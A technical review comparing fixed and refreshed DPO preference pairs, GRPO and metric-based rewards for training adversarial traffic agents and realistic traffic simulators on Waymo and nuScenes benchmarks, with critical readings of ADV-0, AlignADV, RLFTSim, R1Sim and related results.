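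## Fixed preference pairs and pairs refreshed during training

The ranking of two adversarial trajectories by danger depends on the driving model they are used against. After that model trains on them, a trajectory that used to defeat it may be harmless.

### Why pairs go stale

In the worked example, B ranks first at equal weights because the ego holds its course and the car cutting in hits it. Suppose the ego then trains on scenes like B and learns to slow down as soon as a car starts to cut in. The outcomes might change as follows.

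| Trajectory | Against the old ego | Old score | Against the new ego | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hits after 3.2 seconds | 0.50 | hits after 4.0 seconds | 0.00 |
| B | hits after 5.6 seconds | 1.00 | passes 6 metres away | −0.35 |
| C | passes 3 metres away | 0.12 | passes 5 metres away | 0.03 |

The old labels preferred B to A, and both to C, but against the new ego C scores highest and B lowest, so the order of every pair is reversed. An adversary that keeps training on the old pairs still moves towards B. Because the old labels are consistent, DPO has no stopping point, and further training makes the error worse.

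Only the danger score has changed, though. With either ego, B's realism penalty is 1.0 and D crosses the traffic island. Pairs that rank a feasible trajectory above an infeasible one therefore stay correct throughout training, but the correct order can reverse where it depends on a trade-off between danger and realism.

The adversary also changes during training. It may rarely produce the trajectories in its original pairs anymore, so those pairs do little to correct its current mistakes. SAGE's HGPO avoids this by sampling new trajectories from the current adversary, but it appears to score them against a recorded ego path. ADV-0 refreshes both the trajectories and the labels.

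### How ADV-0 refreshes its pairs

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* sets up ADV-0 as a zero-sum game between the ego and an adversary, which take turns training. The ego tries to raise its return, the total reward it collects in a scene, and the adversary tries to lower it.

The return grows with speed and distance covered along the route. Reaching the destination adds 10 points, while crashing or leaving the road subtracts 10 and ends the episode. An adversary can therefore succeed without a collision, for example by making the ego vehicle stall at a junction. CAT and SAGE would give such an attack little or no credit.

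The adversary's ideal distribution is the KL-penalised optimum with −J as the score, where J is the ego's return against a given trajectory. As the ego improves, J changes and shifts the ideal distribution, so the adversary has to keep training.

ADV-0 estimates J from stored paths because simulating every candidate attack would be slow. It keeps the ego's five most recent paths in each scene and compares each candidate trajectory with them. For each path, it calculates how far the ego would get before the two vehicles' outlines overlapped and adds the bonuses and penalties, then averages the results over the five paths. If the ego has never driven in a scene, it first drives through once in unaltered traffic. The stored paths include the ego's reactions to recent attacks, but not how it would react to a new candidate.

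After every five ego updates, ADV-0 trains the adversary on batches of 32 scenes:

1. Draw 32 candidate trajectories per scene from the current adversary, a DenseTNT model.
2. Estimate the latest ego's return against each candidate.
3. Pair the candidates and prefer the one that gives the ego the lower return.
4. Drop pairs whose returns differ by 5 points or less, or whose paths lie within 2 metres of each other.
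5. Apply the DPO loss to up to eight pairs per scene, with the pretrained DenseTNT as the reference model and a β of 0.05.

The ego then trains against the updated adversary. ADV-0 samples each attack from 32 new candidates with weights of exp(−J/0.1), where J is the ego's score. A candidate that lowers the score by half a point more than another is about 150 times as likely to be chosen, so the ego nearly always faces one of the worst attacks.

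The 5-point margin equals half the penalty for a crash, or 5 metres of progress in the estimate. It removes near ties, which the rough estimate could easily rank wrongly. The distance filter removes pairs of almost identical paths, so the adversary learns from attacks that differ in kind. Neither setting needs to be exact. With no margin, about 7.6 pairs per scene remain and the trained ego crashes in 25.5% of tests. The crash rate is 24.0% with a margin of 5, which leaves 4.0 pairs per scene, and 24.4% with a margin of 8, which leaves 2.5.

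### Static DPO against refreshed pairs

The ADV-0 paper compares five ways of training an ego with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm suited to continuous controls such as steering and braking. The static DPO version built its preference pairs once, against the initial ego. It trained the adversary as much as ADV-0 did, then froze the adversary while the ego trained for a million steps.

Another competing method combines adversarial imitation learning with preferences. It trains a second network to score trajectories by how closely they resemble recorded traffic and how they rank by the current ego's returns. A REINFORCE-style policy gradient then raises the probability of high-scoring trajectories.

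The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Adversary during training | Crash rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, recorded traffic only | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| Untuned model, attacks chosen by the ego's return | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| Static DPO | 37.8% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial imitation with preferences | 29.1% | 70.7% |
| ADV-0 with refreshed pairs | 25.5% | 74.3% |

The ego trained with static DPO crashed more often than the ego trained with no adversary, although it completed more of its route. Their safety costs, which cover other violations as well as crashes, were almost the same (0.597 and 0.600). The ego trained with static DPO may therefore have left the road less often but hit other vehicles more often.

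The harm from static DPO could be partly chance. The crash rates with static DPO and with no adversary differ by 3.4 percentage points, and crash rates in these experiments typically vary between seeds by 2 to 6 points. The 12.3-point gap between static DPO and refreshed pairs is much harder to explain by chance.

But that gap has several possible causes, because the static version combined old labels, old trajectories and a frozen adversary. Sampling new trajectories while still scoring them against the initial ego would show how much the labels matter, but nobody has tested this. The initial ego was also probably an untrained network, since ego training starts only after the static pairs exist. If so, the labels reflect which attacks worked against an ego that had not yet learned to drive. Pairs labelled against a competent ego would make a stronger baseline.

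ADV-0 trains egos with six algorithms, each with the untuned adversary and, separately, with refreshed pairs. TD3 is also the algorithm that benefits most from refreshed pairs.

| Ego's training algorithm | Crash rate, untuned adversary | Crash rate, refreshed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| SAC | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| PPO with a safety constraint | 25.3% | 23.6% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 24.8% | 23.9% |
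| PPO | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| GRPO | 23.7% | 23.5% |

Refreshed pairs lower the crash rate in every row, but by less than 2 points in every row except the first. The average crash rate falls from 25.8% to 24.0%, and route completion rises from 68.3% to 71.0%. The main comparison leaves out CAT, which needs no tuning of the adversary. With TD3, the ego trained on CAT's attacks crashed in 28.1% of the same tests, a lower rate than with adversarial imitation and only 2.6 points higher than with refreshed pairs.

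Much of ADV-0's strength as an attacker likewise comes from choosing among candidates. An ego trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 12.5% of scenes when the untuned model chose attacks by its own probabilities, and in 36.3% when ADV-0 chose the candidate with the lowest estimated return. Tuning on refreshed pairs raised the crash rate only to 40.7%, but it also changed the kind of attack. The share of scenes with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%, and the share involving rare types of traffic situation rose from 14% to 25%.

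### The untested case against policy gradients

ADV-0 uses preference pairs to avoid the instability it expects from a policy gradient. It argues that whole trajectories make gradient estimates very noisy and that a zero-sum game can push the adversary into a single mode of attack. The direct evidence is thin. The paper reports that adversaries trained from scratch by reinforcement learning failed to converge in preliminary experiments, but it gives no data, and an adversary that starts from a pretrained motion model has an easier task.

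The results of the rival imitation method weaken the argument. The method trained its adversary by policy gradient over complete trajectories. It used the same KL constraint as ADV-0 and, like ADV-0, ranked attacks by the current ego's returns. Its ego's crash rate was 8.7 points lower than that of the ego trained with static DPO. This suggests that up-to-date labels may matter more than the choice between a preference loss and a policy gradient.

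The rival method's results don't show which of those two is better, because the method also rewards resemblance to recorded traffic. Its crash rate is higher than ADV-0's (29.1% against 25.5%), but the difference could come from that reward, from the policy gradient or from the difficulty of training the second network. A direct test would apply GRPO to the same DenseTNT adversary, with the ego's return as the score and the same schedule of updates.

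### Where ADV-0 uses GRPO

In ADV-0's results, labels such as "ADV-0 (GRPO)" and "GRPO Finetuned" mean that the ego or planner was trained with GRPO, which is reward-based. The adversary learned from preference pairs throughout, so these results do not provide such a test.

With ordinary GRPO, a crash at the end of an episode also lowered the probability of all the good driving before it, and the ego's training collapsed. ADV-0 instead ran six episodes from the same starting point and compared their remaining rewards at each moment, so that an action gets credit only for what follows it. Once an episode ends, its remaining reward counts as zero, so surviving longer normally scores better than crashing early.

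The ADV-0 paper also used GRPO to train two planners against ADV-0's attacks. Both had first learned by imitation. PlanTF scores a set of possible trajectories, and SMART builds one move by move. For each situation, a formula scored several candidate plans over the next two seconds for progress, collisions, leaving the road, comfort and speed. After this training, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. There was no comparison with a planner tuned by GRPO on unaltered scenes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

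### Labels from a cheap estimate

ADV-0's developers checked the estimated returns against 12,800 full simulations in which the ego could react. The simulations covered 32 candidates in each of 20 unseen scenes, at four stages of training and with five seeds. The estimate ranked 80% of pairs correctly, counting only pairs whose true returns differed by more than 5 points. It identified the most damaging candidate 61% of the time and placed it among the top four 84% of the time.

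More accurate labels would hardly have lowered the crash rate. Ego vehicles crashed in 24.0% of tests when the adversary trained on estimated returns, and in 23.7% when it trained on returns from full simulation. A cruder estimate that considered only collisions raised the rate to 27.0%. What the score measures therefore seems to matter more than how precisely ADV-0 calculates it.

The next table shows what happened when different methods chose the attack.

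| Attack chosen by | Ego's return | Crashes | Failures without a collision | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 43.2 | 31% | 7% | 9.8 |
| Collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% | 12.0 |
| ADV-0's estimate | 29.9 | 51% | 21% | 11.4 |
| Full simulation | 27.6 | 54% | 23% | 11.5 |

Choosing attacks by the ego's return finds far more non-collision failures. These attacks are less realistic than randomly chosen candidates, but slightly more realistic than attacks chosen only for collisions. The realism penalty follows Nie and colleagues' formula. In their tests, the kinematic and behavioural penalties total 12.1 for CAT and 3.9 for SAGE. ADV-0's penalty is much closer to CAT's than to SAGE's, although the egos and scenes differ.

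That is not surprising, because ADV-0 labels pairs without penalising implausible driving or checking whether the adversary stays on the road. In the worked example, D would probably be preferred in all its pairs, since it stops the ego earliest. Only the reference model constrains the adversary, and at a β of 0.05 the constraint is weak. If two trajectories are equally probable under the reference model and differ by 5 points in the ego's return, the ideal distribution makes the more damaging one about 10^43 times as probable. Any realism the adversary keeps must therefore come mainly from its small training steps and from what the pretrained model can generate.

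Refreshing the pairs also takes time. On two professional graphics cards, a million steps of ego training took 5.9 hours with refreshed pairs, 4.5 hours with the untuned adversary and 4.0 hours with CAT. Peak memory use was 23.4 gigabytes with refreshed pairs and 18.9 gigabytes with CAT. In 5.9 hours CAT could train an ego for nearly 1.5 million steps, but every ego in the comparisons was trained for the same number of steps rather than the same time. There are no timings for static DPO or adversarial imitation.

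### From generated attacks to real traffic

An ego that survives generated attacks may still fail in real danger. ADV-0 therefore also tests egos on 500 further Waymo scenes with close encounters, hard braking or unusual traffic. When the surrounding cars could react, egos trained with refreshed pairs had near misses in 63% of episodes, compared with 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained without an adversary. The egos trained with refreshed pairs also drove more smoothly and kept larger safety margins.

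These results do not include a crash rate. A near miss counts only if no collision follows, so fewer near misses could mean more crashes, though the larger margins make that unlikely. The untuned adversary is also missing from this test, so the contribution of refreshed pairs is unknown.

A theorem provides a more general assurance that the ego's return in real traffic is at least its return against the adversary, minus a term that grows with the KL divergence between the adversary and the reference model. With ADV-0's discount factor of 0.99, that term is about 140 times the maximum possible return, multiplied by the square root of the divergence. The term exceeds the maximum return once the divergence passes 0.00005, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for almost any adversary that has learned something. The proof also assumes that the reference model closely reproduces real traffic.

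### Fixed pairs that remove unsolvable scenes

A zero-sum adversary gains most in scenes the ego cannot escape, where the ego learns little. Mei and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of pairs to remove such scenes. Their system, AlignADV, also starts from DenseTNT, but its labels depend on whether a rule-based expert driver could get through the scene.

AlignADV tests each candidate attack in a simulation where the expert takes the ego's place. The attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. DPO then trains the generator to prefer solvable attacks to unsolvable ones. If all 32 candidates in a scene are solvable, AlignADV makes no pairs from that scene. If none are solvable, it prefers attacks that let the expert get further along the route.

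The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20. The percentages that Mei and colleagues give imply about 15,360 candidates in total, or 32 for each of their 480 base scenes, so about 4% were unsolvable before training and 0.13% after it. Those 480 scenes include the 382 in the training set, so the result on entirely new scenes could be worse. The attacks remained dangerous, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after training, and the variety of trajectories barely changed.

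Mei and colleagues then trained egos with TD3 and tested them on 98 other scenes.

| Ego trained on | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% | 65.8% |
| CAT's attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, sampled by predicted difficulty | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% | 71.7% |

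Solvable attacks gave better results than CAT's attacks on every measure, but the difference in crashes in recorded traffic was smaller than the variation between seeds. The difference under attack was somewhat clearer. The ego also learned faster with solvable attacks, bringing its crash rate in recorded traffic below 16% in about 693,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT.

Static DPO helped here but seemed to do harm in the ADV-0 experiments, probably because the labels concern different things. AlignADV's labels depend on whether a fixed expert can escape an attack, which does not change as the ego learns, so they cannot become outdated. AlignADV still adapts to the ego by choosing each attack against the current ego. Its full version also predicts which scenes the ego would fail and samples those more often. That sampling accounts for the last row's improvement.

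The expert's labels also contain errors. The expert is given every other vehicle's future path, so it may get through scenes that no ordinary driver could. It also responds to threats only by braking or accelerating along its route, so a scene that a driver could escape only by swerving would count as unsolvable. Refreshing the pairs would repeat these errors, but a better expert or several different experts could reduce them.

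### Why fresh samples help even when labels stay valid

Research on language models can separate the effects of fresh samples and outdated labels, because the preferences usually stay the same during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online training, which samples responses from the current model, with offline training on a fixed dataset, using the IPO loss for both. A large preference model stood in for human judges, and a smaller one, trained on the same fixed dataset, labelled the online samples.

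On four tasks, online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model. It also reached a higher peak before overtraining set in. This is surprising because the online method had no extra information about the true preferences.

Online training may work better than offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training another model on the same pairs in random order. On three of the four tasks, this did little better than ordinary offline training. Performance fell when the pairs were shuffled heavily but not when they were shuffled lightly. A pair seems to be most useful while the model still produces responses like the ones in it.

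Higher-quality pairs of responses, taken from a fully trained online model, improved the offline model only slightly. Larger models did not remove the gap between offline and online training either.

Models trained offline picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs, compared with less than 50% for models trained online, but the offline models wrote worse responses. A low preference loss is therefore poor evidence that a model writes better responses, which is another reason to be cautious about the loss curves that favour HGPO over standard DPO.

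Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical explanation based on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a tuned model might produce. They prove that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the data cover every possible response. Their definition of coverage requires that no model can assign any response more than C times its probability in the data. If a trajectory has probability one in a million in the data, C must be at least a million, because a model could produce that trajectory every time. Coverage is weakest for rare but effective attacks.

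Online reinforcement learning only needs its preference data to cover models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. It measures the KL penalty on samples from the model being trained, so it can detect and correct a drift towards improbable responses. DPO does not measure the penalty on such samples, and Song and colleagues show that the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model can become infinite.

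The shuffling experiment, in which wider data did not help, does not contradict this theory because it does not test the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove. A saved online run still covers only a small part of all possible responses, and training on it offline still does not measure the KL penalty on new samples. The experiment does rule out the variety of the data as a sufficient explanation.

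Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task, HyPO produced better summaries than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. For an adversary, the penalty would take little compute, because it needs only trajectories and their probabilities under two models, with no simulation of the ego. It could stop the adversary from drifting into implausible driving, but it would not correct labels made outdated by changes in the ego.

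Online training also has an advantage in driving that it lacked in these language experiments. Tang and colleagues note that online methods have a clear edge when they can obtain the true reward for each new sample. In driving, a simulator or scoring formula can evaluate every new trajectory directly, whereas the online method in Tang and colleagues' experiments relied on a learned estimate of preferences.

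How often an adversary needs new pairs remains an open question. ADV-0 tunes the interval between updates but does not report how the results depend on it. Light shuffling is harmless, which suggests that slightly old trajectories do little harm. Labels may become outdated sooner than trajectories, especially early in training, when the ego's behaviour changes fastest.

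## Preference pairs and rewards in realistic traffic simulation

A traffic simulator should make road users behave as real ones do. Recorded traffic provides a fixed target, so preference labels do not go out of date as they do for an adversary that trains against an improving ego vehicle. But developers also want simulated cars to crash less often than they do when trained by imitation alone, and they want to choose where a car goes or how assertively it drives. Pursuing either goal can make the model's behaviour less like ordinary traffic.

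### How the Waymo benchmark measures realism

Most of this work uses the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a model simulates eight seconds of each scene 32 times, for up to 128 road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, criticises earlier motion-forecasting benchmarks for testing models only in open loop. The rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page therefore require a model to compute each step from the preceding ones and to make a new prediction at least once every second.

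The main score, the realism meta metric, combines the histogram likelihoods described earlier, with 20 ranges of values for each feature. In Ahmadi and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the score is

Σ_d w_d · [∏ P_d,a(k_d,a,t)]^(1/|V|).

Here w_d is the weight of feature d, and k_d,a,t is the range that contains the recorded value for road user a at time t. P_d,a is the share of simulated values in that range, and V is the set of road users and times included. The term in brackets is a geometric mean of probabilities.

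Suppose a recorded car spends half its time at about 5 metres per second and half at about 10. If the simulations spend 80% of their time at the lower speed and 20% at the higher, the speed score is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.40. An exact copy of the recording gets √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.50, which is the highest possible score for this car. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the recorded trajectories score only 0.8293 overall, for the same reason.

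The formula pools all time steps, so the metric is less strict than a comparison of positions, and a car that brakes two seconds late can score as well as one that brakes on time. In the 2025 version, collisions and leaving the road have a weight of 0.25 each, so these two safety features make up half the score. Four features of speed and turning share 0.20, and the remaining 0.30 covers gaps to other road users, time to collision, distance to the road edge and red lights. A simulator full of adversarial vehicles that succeed in causing crashes would score badly, because real vehicles rarely crash.

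Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* uses the benchmark as a case study of how hard it is to reduce human-likeness to one number. Ahmadi and colleagues also warn that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is flawed.

A more immediate problem with using the metric as a reward is that it is sparse. Each of the 32 simulations has sixteen half-second moves, so one score covers 512 moves for every road user, and we can't tell from it which simulation contained a crash. Scoring smaller groups gives more scores, but each one is noisier.

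### Four methods on the same simulator

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained the same simulator with DPO and with reward-based methods, which no other project in this section did. Their base model was the 7-million-parameter version of SMART, which builds trajectories one move at a time.

Before the comparison, SMART had learned by imitation and then by a supervised method called CAT-K. In CAT-K, the model simulates a scene and, at each step, takes whichever of its K most probable moves keeps it closest to the recording. It then learns to choose those moves, which teaches it to recover from its own small errors without any reward.

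The table shows the realism score and the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest simulated one.

| Further training | Realism | Distance of closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7734 | 1.398 |
| PPO | 0.7611 | 1.513 |
| DPO | 0.7682 | 1.547 |
| GRPO | 0.7701 | 1.455 |
| MPO | 0.7740 | 1.422 |

PPO, DPO and GRPO all made the simulator less realistic. GRPO did slightly better than DPO on both realism and distance. DPO beat PPO on realism but had the largest distance. Only metric-oriented policy optimisation (MPO), Pei and colleagues' method, raised the realism score.

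Most of these differences are small compared with the likely noise. Pei and colleagues used 2% of the validation scenes, or about 880. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 for a similar model on all 44,097 scenes, which implies a standard error of about 0.0023 on 880 scenes. GRPO's lead over DPO is 0.0019, and MPO's gain over no further training is 0.0006. Testing every model on the same scenes removes some of the noise, and Pei and colleagues cite evidence that the small set leads to the same conclusions as the full one. Even so, the evidence that PPO did harm is stronger than the evidence that GRPO is better than DPO.

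Pei and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to its critic, which is hard to train. They suggest that DPO and GRPO can learn to favour poor behaviour because they depend on the candidates that the model happens to sample. But MPO also learns from sampled simulations, and other experiments point to more specific explanations for DPO and GRPO.

### What preference pairs need in order to work

Pei and colleagues do not say how they ranked simulations for DPO or how many pairs they used. Tian and Goel show that both the ranking method and the number of pairs matter. Their method, DPA-OMF, improved a 1-million-parameter version of MotionLM using only preference pairs.

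For each training scene, they drew 64 simulations from the pretrained model and ranked them by their distance from the recording. They then paired the 16 closest with the 16 farthest and discarded the middle 32. If they used every scene in the Waymo training set, this took about 31 million simulations.

The distance compares five features at each moment: collisions (weight 10), distance to the road edge (5), clearance from others (2), control effort (1) and speed (1). Optimal transport matches simulated moments with recorded ones in the way that gives the smallest total difference. If a simulated car stops smoothly but a second late, its stationary moments can still match the recorded car's with little difference. Comparing positions at each instant would penalise the whole delay.

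| Training | Realism | Distance of closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Imitation of the 32 closest simulations | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Pairs ranked by position error | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Recording preferred to every simulation | 0.720 | 1.539 |

Supervised tuning on the best simulations achieved little, although it used the same ranking as DPA-OMF. It raised the probability of both good and bad simulations, probably because they came from the same model and had much in common. Training on preference pairs lowered the probability of the bad ones.

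Using the recording as the preferred example also failed. The pretrained model already gave recordings a much higher probability than its own simulations, so it could achieve a low loss without learning which simulations were better. After this training, it ranked pairs of simulations correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 84% for DPA-OMF. Tian and Goel also trained a classifier to tell recordings from simulations, but it relied heavily on smoothness. It scored a smooth simulation in which vehicles got stuck higher than a more human-like one with zigzag paths.

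The choice of features determines which goals suffer. Ranking by collisions alone raised realism slightly, to 0.724, while ranking by comfort alone lowered it to 0.705 and ranking by progress alone to 0.710. With all five features, the score for staying on the map rose from 0.815 to 0.867 and the score for interactions from 0.778 to 0.786. The score for speed and turning fell from 0.417 to 0.415.

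Tian and Goel also found that tuning with too few pairs, an average of half a pair per scene, moved the model away from the reference model and made it less realistic than before. More pairs gave better results at the same KL divergence, but realism fell again when the divergence grew too large. Pei and colleagues' DPO model may have lost realism because it had too few pairs or a poor ranking.

The starting models also differ. Tian and Goel's was smaller and had not gone through CAT-K, so it had more room to improve. Their gain of 0.018 is far larger than any reward-based gain on a fully trained SMART, but this does not show that preference pairs are the better method, because Ahmadi and colleagues' reward-based method raised realism by a similar amount, from 0.7507 to 0.7642, on a SMART model with only one pass of pretraining.

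Tian and Goel's comparison of their model, DPA-OMF, with Trajeglish, a model 35 times larger, is unreliable. They list the same three sub-scores for both models but overall scores of 0.739 for DPA-OMF and 0.721 for Trajeglish, so at least one of the two rows must be wrong.

Human labels would have been impractical at this scale. In a small study, people took 0.7 seconds to rank a pair of simulations with one road user and 42 seconds to rank a pair with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need 633 days to label their dataset. They did not test reinforcement learning with the same distance as a reward, because they expected optimal transport at every training step to take too much computation.

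### Why ordinary GRPO may have failed

A simpler explanation for the GRPO results may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. While developing their simulator, R1Sim, Wang and colleagues also found that standard GRPO made SMART less realistic, lowering its realism score on validation scenes from 0.7654 to 0.7619. When they still subtracted the group's mean reward but no longer divided by the standard deviation, the score rose to 0.7675.

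MPO also leaves out the division. It calculates the advantage as r − 0.77, where r is the realism score and 0.77 is roughly the model's average before this training. Apart from its KL penalty, MPO has the same gradient as REINFORCE with a constant baseline. In principle, the choice of constant affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. Pei and colleagues think 0.77 works best because it rewards and penalises the right share of simulations, but their scores with 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78 differ by at most 0.0013, which could be chance.

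A fixed threshold should make training noisier because scenes differ so much in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' tests, realism was about 0.90 in the easiest 2% of scenes and 0.54 in the hardest. With a threshold of 0.77, MPO would reinforce nearly everything the model did in the easy scenes and discourage nearly everything in the hard ones. Subtracting each group's mean avoids this. A fair test of Pei and colleagues' explanation would compare MPO with a version of GRPO that omits the division, which they did not include.

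R1Sim also widens the sampling when the model is uncertain. Instead of fixing the number K of candidate moves, Wang and colleagues set

K = 16 + 64/(1 + exp(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. They describe 16 and 80 as the limits, but entropy is never negative, so K cannot fall below 48. The method therefore varies the range less than the limits suggest.

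Sampling this way raised realism from 0.7654 to 0.7670 without any reward-based training. The revised GRPO and the new sampling together reached 0.7683, so sampling alone could account for about half of the improvement. The scores are averages over five runs, for which Wang and colleagues report spreads of 0.01 to 0.03 without giving units. If the spreads are on the same scale as the scores, they exceed all of these differences.

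The form of the reward also affects the score. R1Sim multiplies its safety and realism terms at every move and scored 0.7683. Adding the terms instead gave 0.7644, and a single reward at the end of the simulation gave 0.7635. The product did best despite the loophole described earlier, which may seldom have mattered because few simulated vehicles collide.

### Rewards from the realism metric

RLFTSim, a method by Ahmadi and colleagues, rewards each simulation according to how the realism score changes when that simulation is left out. The reward for simulation i is the average of all the leave-one-out scores minus the score without i.

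Suppose four simulations give leave-one-out scores of 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.79. The average is 0.775. The fourth simulation's reward is 0.775 − 0.79 = −0.015, because the set is more realistic without it. Each of the others gets 0.005. The rewards always add to zero, so they need no separate baseline. REINFORCE then trains the model on them, with a KL penalty against the pretrained SMART.

Four simulations per scene were enough, and training took one pass through the data, or about 2 million simulations. With groups of four, the method strictly improves the expected score of three simulations, whereas the benchmark uses 32. Ahmadi and colleagues note that this gap is negligible for large groups, but it may matter for groups this small.

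They compared several rewards on the full validation set.

| Reward | Realism | Distance of closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained SMART) | 0.7804 | 1.302 |
| Leave-one-out realism | 0.7830 | 1.315 |
| Each simulation's own realism score | 0.7821 | 1.323 |
| Distance from the recording | 0.7801 | 1.320 |
| Collisions, leaving the road and distance | 0.7803 | 1.331 |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 |

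Most of the gain comes from using the realism metric at all, since scoring each simulation separately and comparing it with the average of the others achieves about two thirds of the improvement. The leave-one-out reward does better by a small but statistically significant margin, because Ahmadi and colleagues tested all the models on the same 44,097 scenes.

The leave-one-out reward improved both realism and safety. On a fifth of the validation scenes, it cut the collision rate from 5.67% to 4.53% and the off-road rate from 15.14% to 14.71%. A reward based only on collisions and leaving the road lowered these rates to 4.51% and 13.95% but left realism at 0.7769, so vehicles can evidently become safer without driving more like people.

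### Which scores are comparable

Three teams tuned 7-million-parameter versions of SMART but did not all use the same version of the metric. Waymo's *Sim Agents* leaderboard added a red-light score in 2025 and changed which vehicles count towards time to collision. The table gives results on the hidden test scenes.

| Project | Model before reward-based training | Before | After | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
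| Pei and colleagues | Imitation and CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.7858 | 2025 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Imitation | 0.7824 | 0.7867 | 2025 weights, perfect red-light score assumed |
| Wang and colleagues | Imitation | 0.7591 | 0.7675 | Older |
| Wang and colleagues | Imitation and CAT-K | 0.7687 | 0.7688 | Older |

Changing the version can affect a score more than any of the training methods did. Wang and colleagues list SMART at 0.7591, while Ahmadi and colleagues list what appears to be the same entry at 0.7755. R1Sim's final scores are therefore not comparable with the other two projects', and neither are Tian and Goel's.

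The two sets of 2025 scores need a smaller correction. SMART models score about 0.98 on red lights, which have a weight of 0.05, so assuming a perfect score adds about 0.001 to the total. Without that 0.001, RLFTSim would score about 0.7857, almost the same as Pei and colleagues' 0.7858. Both are about 0.001 above CAT-K's 0.7846.

Reward-based training improves little on supervised training with CAT-K. In Wang and colleagues' results, it gained 0.0084 over imitation but only 0.0001 over CAT-K. Ahmadi and colleagues applied both methods to the same pretrained model. On a fifth of the validation scenes, CAT-K raised realism from 0.7769 to 0.7810, and the reward-based RLFTSim raised it to 0.7818. Those gains close only about 8% and 9% of the gap between the pretrained model's score and that of the recorded trajectories.

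Pei and colleagues got their final result by following MPO with a second round of supervised training with CAT-K. They argue that reward-based training makes the model forget some of the recorded behaviour and that the second round restores it. On the small validation set, realism was 0.7740 after MPO and 0.7746 after the second round, while two rounds of CAT-K without MPO gave 0.7730. On the test scenes, the full sequence scored higher than CAT-K alone on collisions (0.9709 against 0.9702), staying on the road (0.9554 against 0.9524) and red lights (0.9817 against 0.9805).

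### Telling simulated cars where to go

A realistic simulator chooses for itself what each car does. To test a particular situation, a developer may want one car to turn left instead of going straight on. RLFTSim has a second mode for this, which gives road users destinations and trains the model with

(1 − λ) × realism reward + λ × goal reward,

where λ is 0.1. The goal reward is the share of road users that succeed. Under the "soft" rule, a road user succeeds by passing within 2 metres of its destination at any time, and under the "hard" rule it must finish there.

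The goal reward may influence training more than realism does, even though its weight is 0.1 and the weight on realism is nine times as large. Leaving out one simulation usually changes the realism score only slightly, whereas the goal reward can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Some goals are so hard to reach that the model would rarely earn a reward. Ahmadi and colleagues add easier goals by taking the most realistic simulation in a group and treating the places where its road users ended up as new destinations. They also tried two ways of specifying the destination to the model, either adding its coordinates to the description of each road user or marking the piece of road where it lies.

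| Version | Missed recorded destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| No destination given | 16.6% | 0.7830 |
| Marked road, soft rule | 9.2% | 0.7819 |
| Marked road, hard rule | 13.4% | 0.7827 |
| Coordinates, soft rule | 10.5% | 0.7776 |
| Coordinates, hard rule | 15.0% | 0.7774 |

Marking the road costs little realism. Coordinates cost more than reward-based training had gained, leaving the simulator below the pretrained SMART's 0.7804.

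But these destinations come from the recordings, so a realistic car would often reach them anyway. In a harder test, Ahmadi and colleagues chose alternative manoeuvres by hand in 100 scenes. With the soft rule, the model with coordinates passed 75.3% of the new destinations and the one with marked roads 64.5%, compared with 42.9% for the pretrained model. The less realistic version gave better control where control was most needed. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report how realistic the simulations were in this test.

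### DPO for a guided diffusion model

In *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025) use preference pairs to control the traffic a model generates. They trained their model, MuDi-Pro, on nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of driving in two cities. As the model removes noise from a trajectory, guided sampling adjusts the result at every step to satisfy rules such as avoiding collisions or keeping to a target speed. Strong adjustments can make the trajectories unrealistic.

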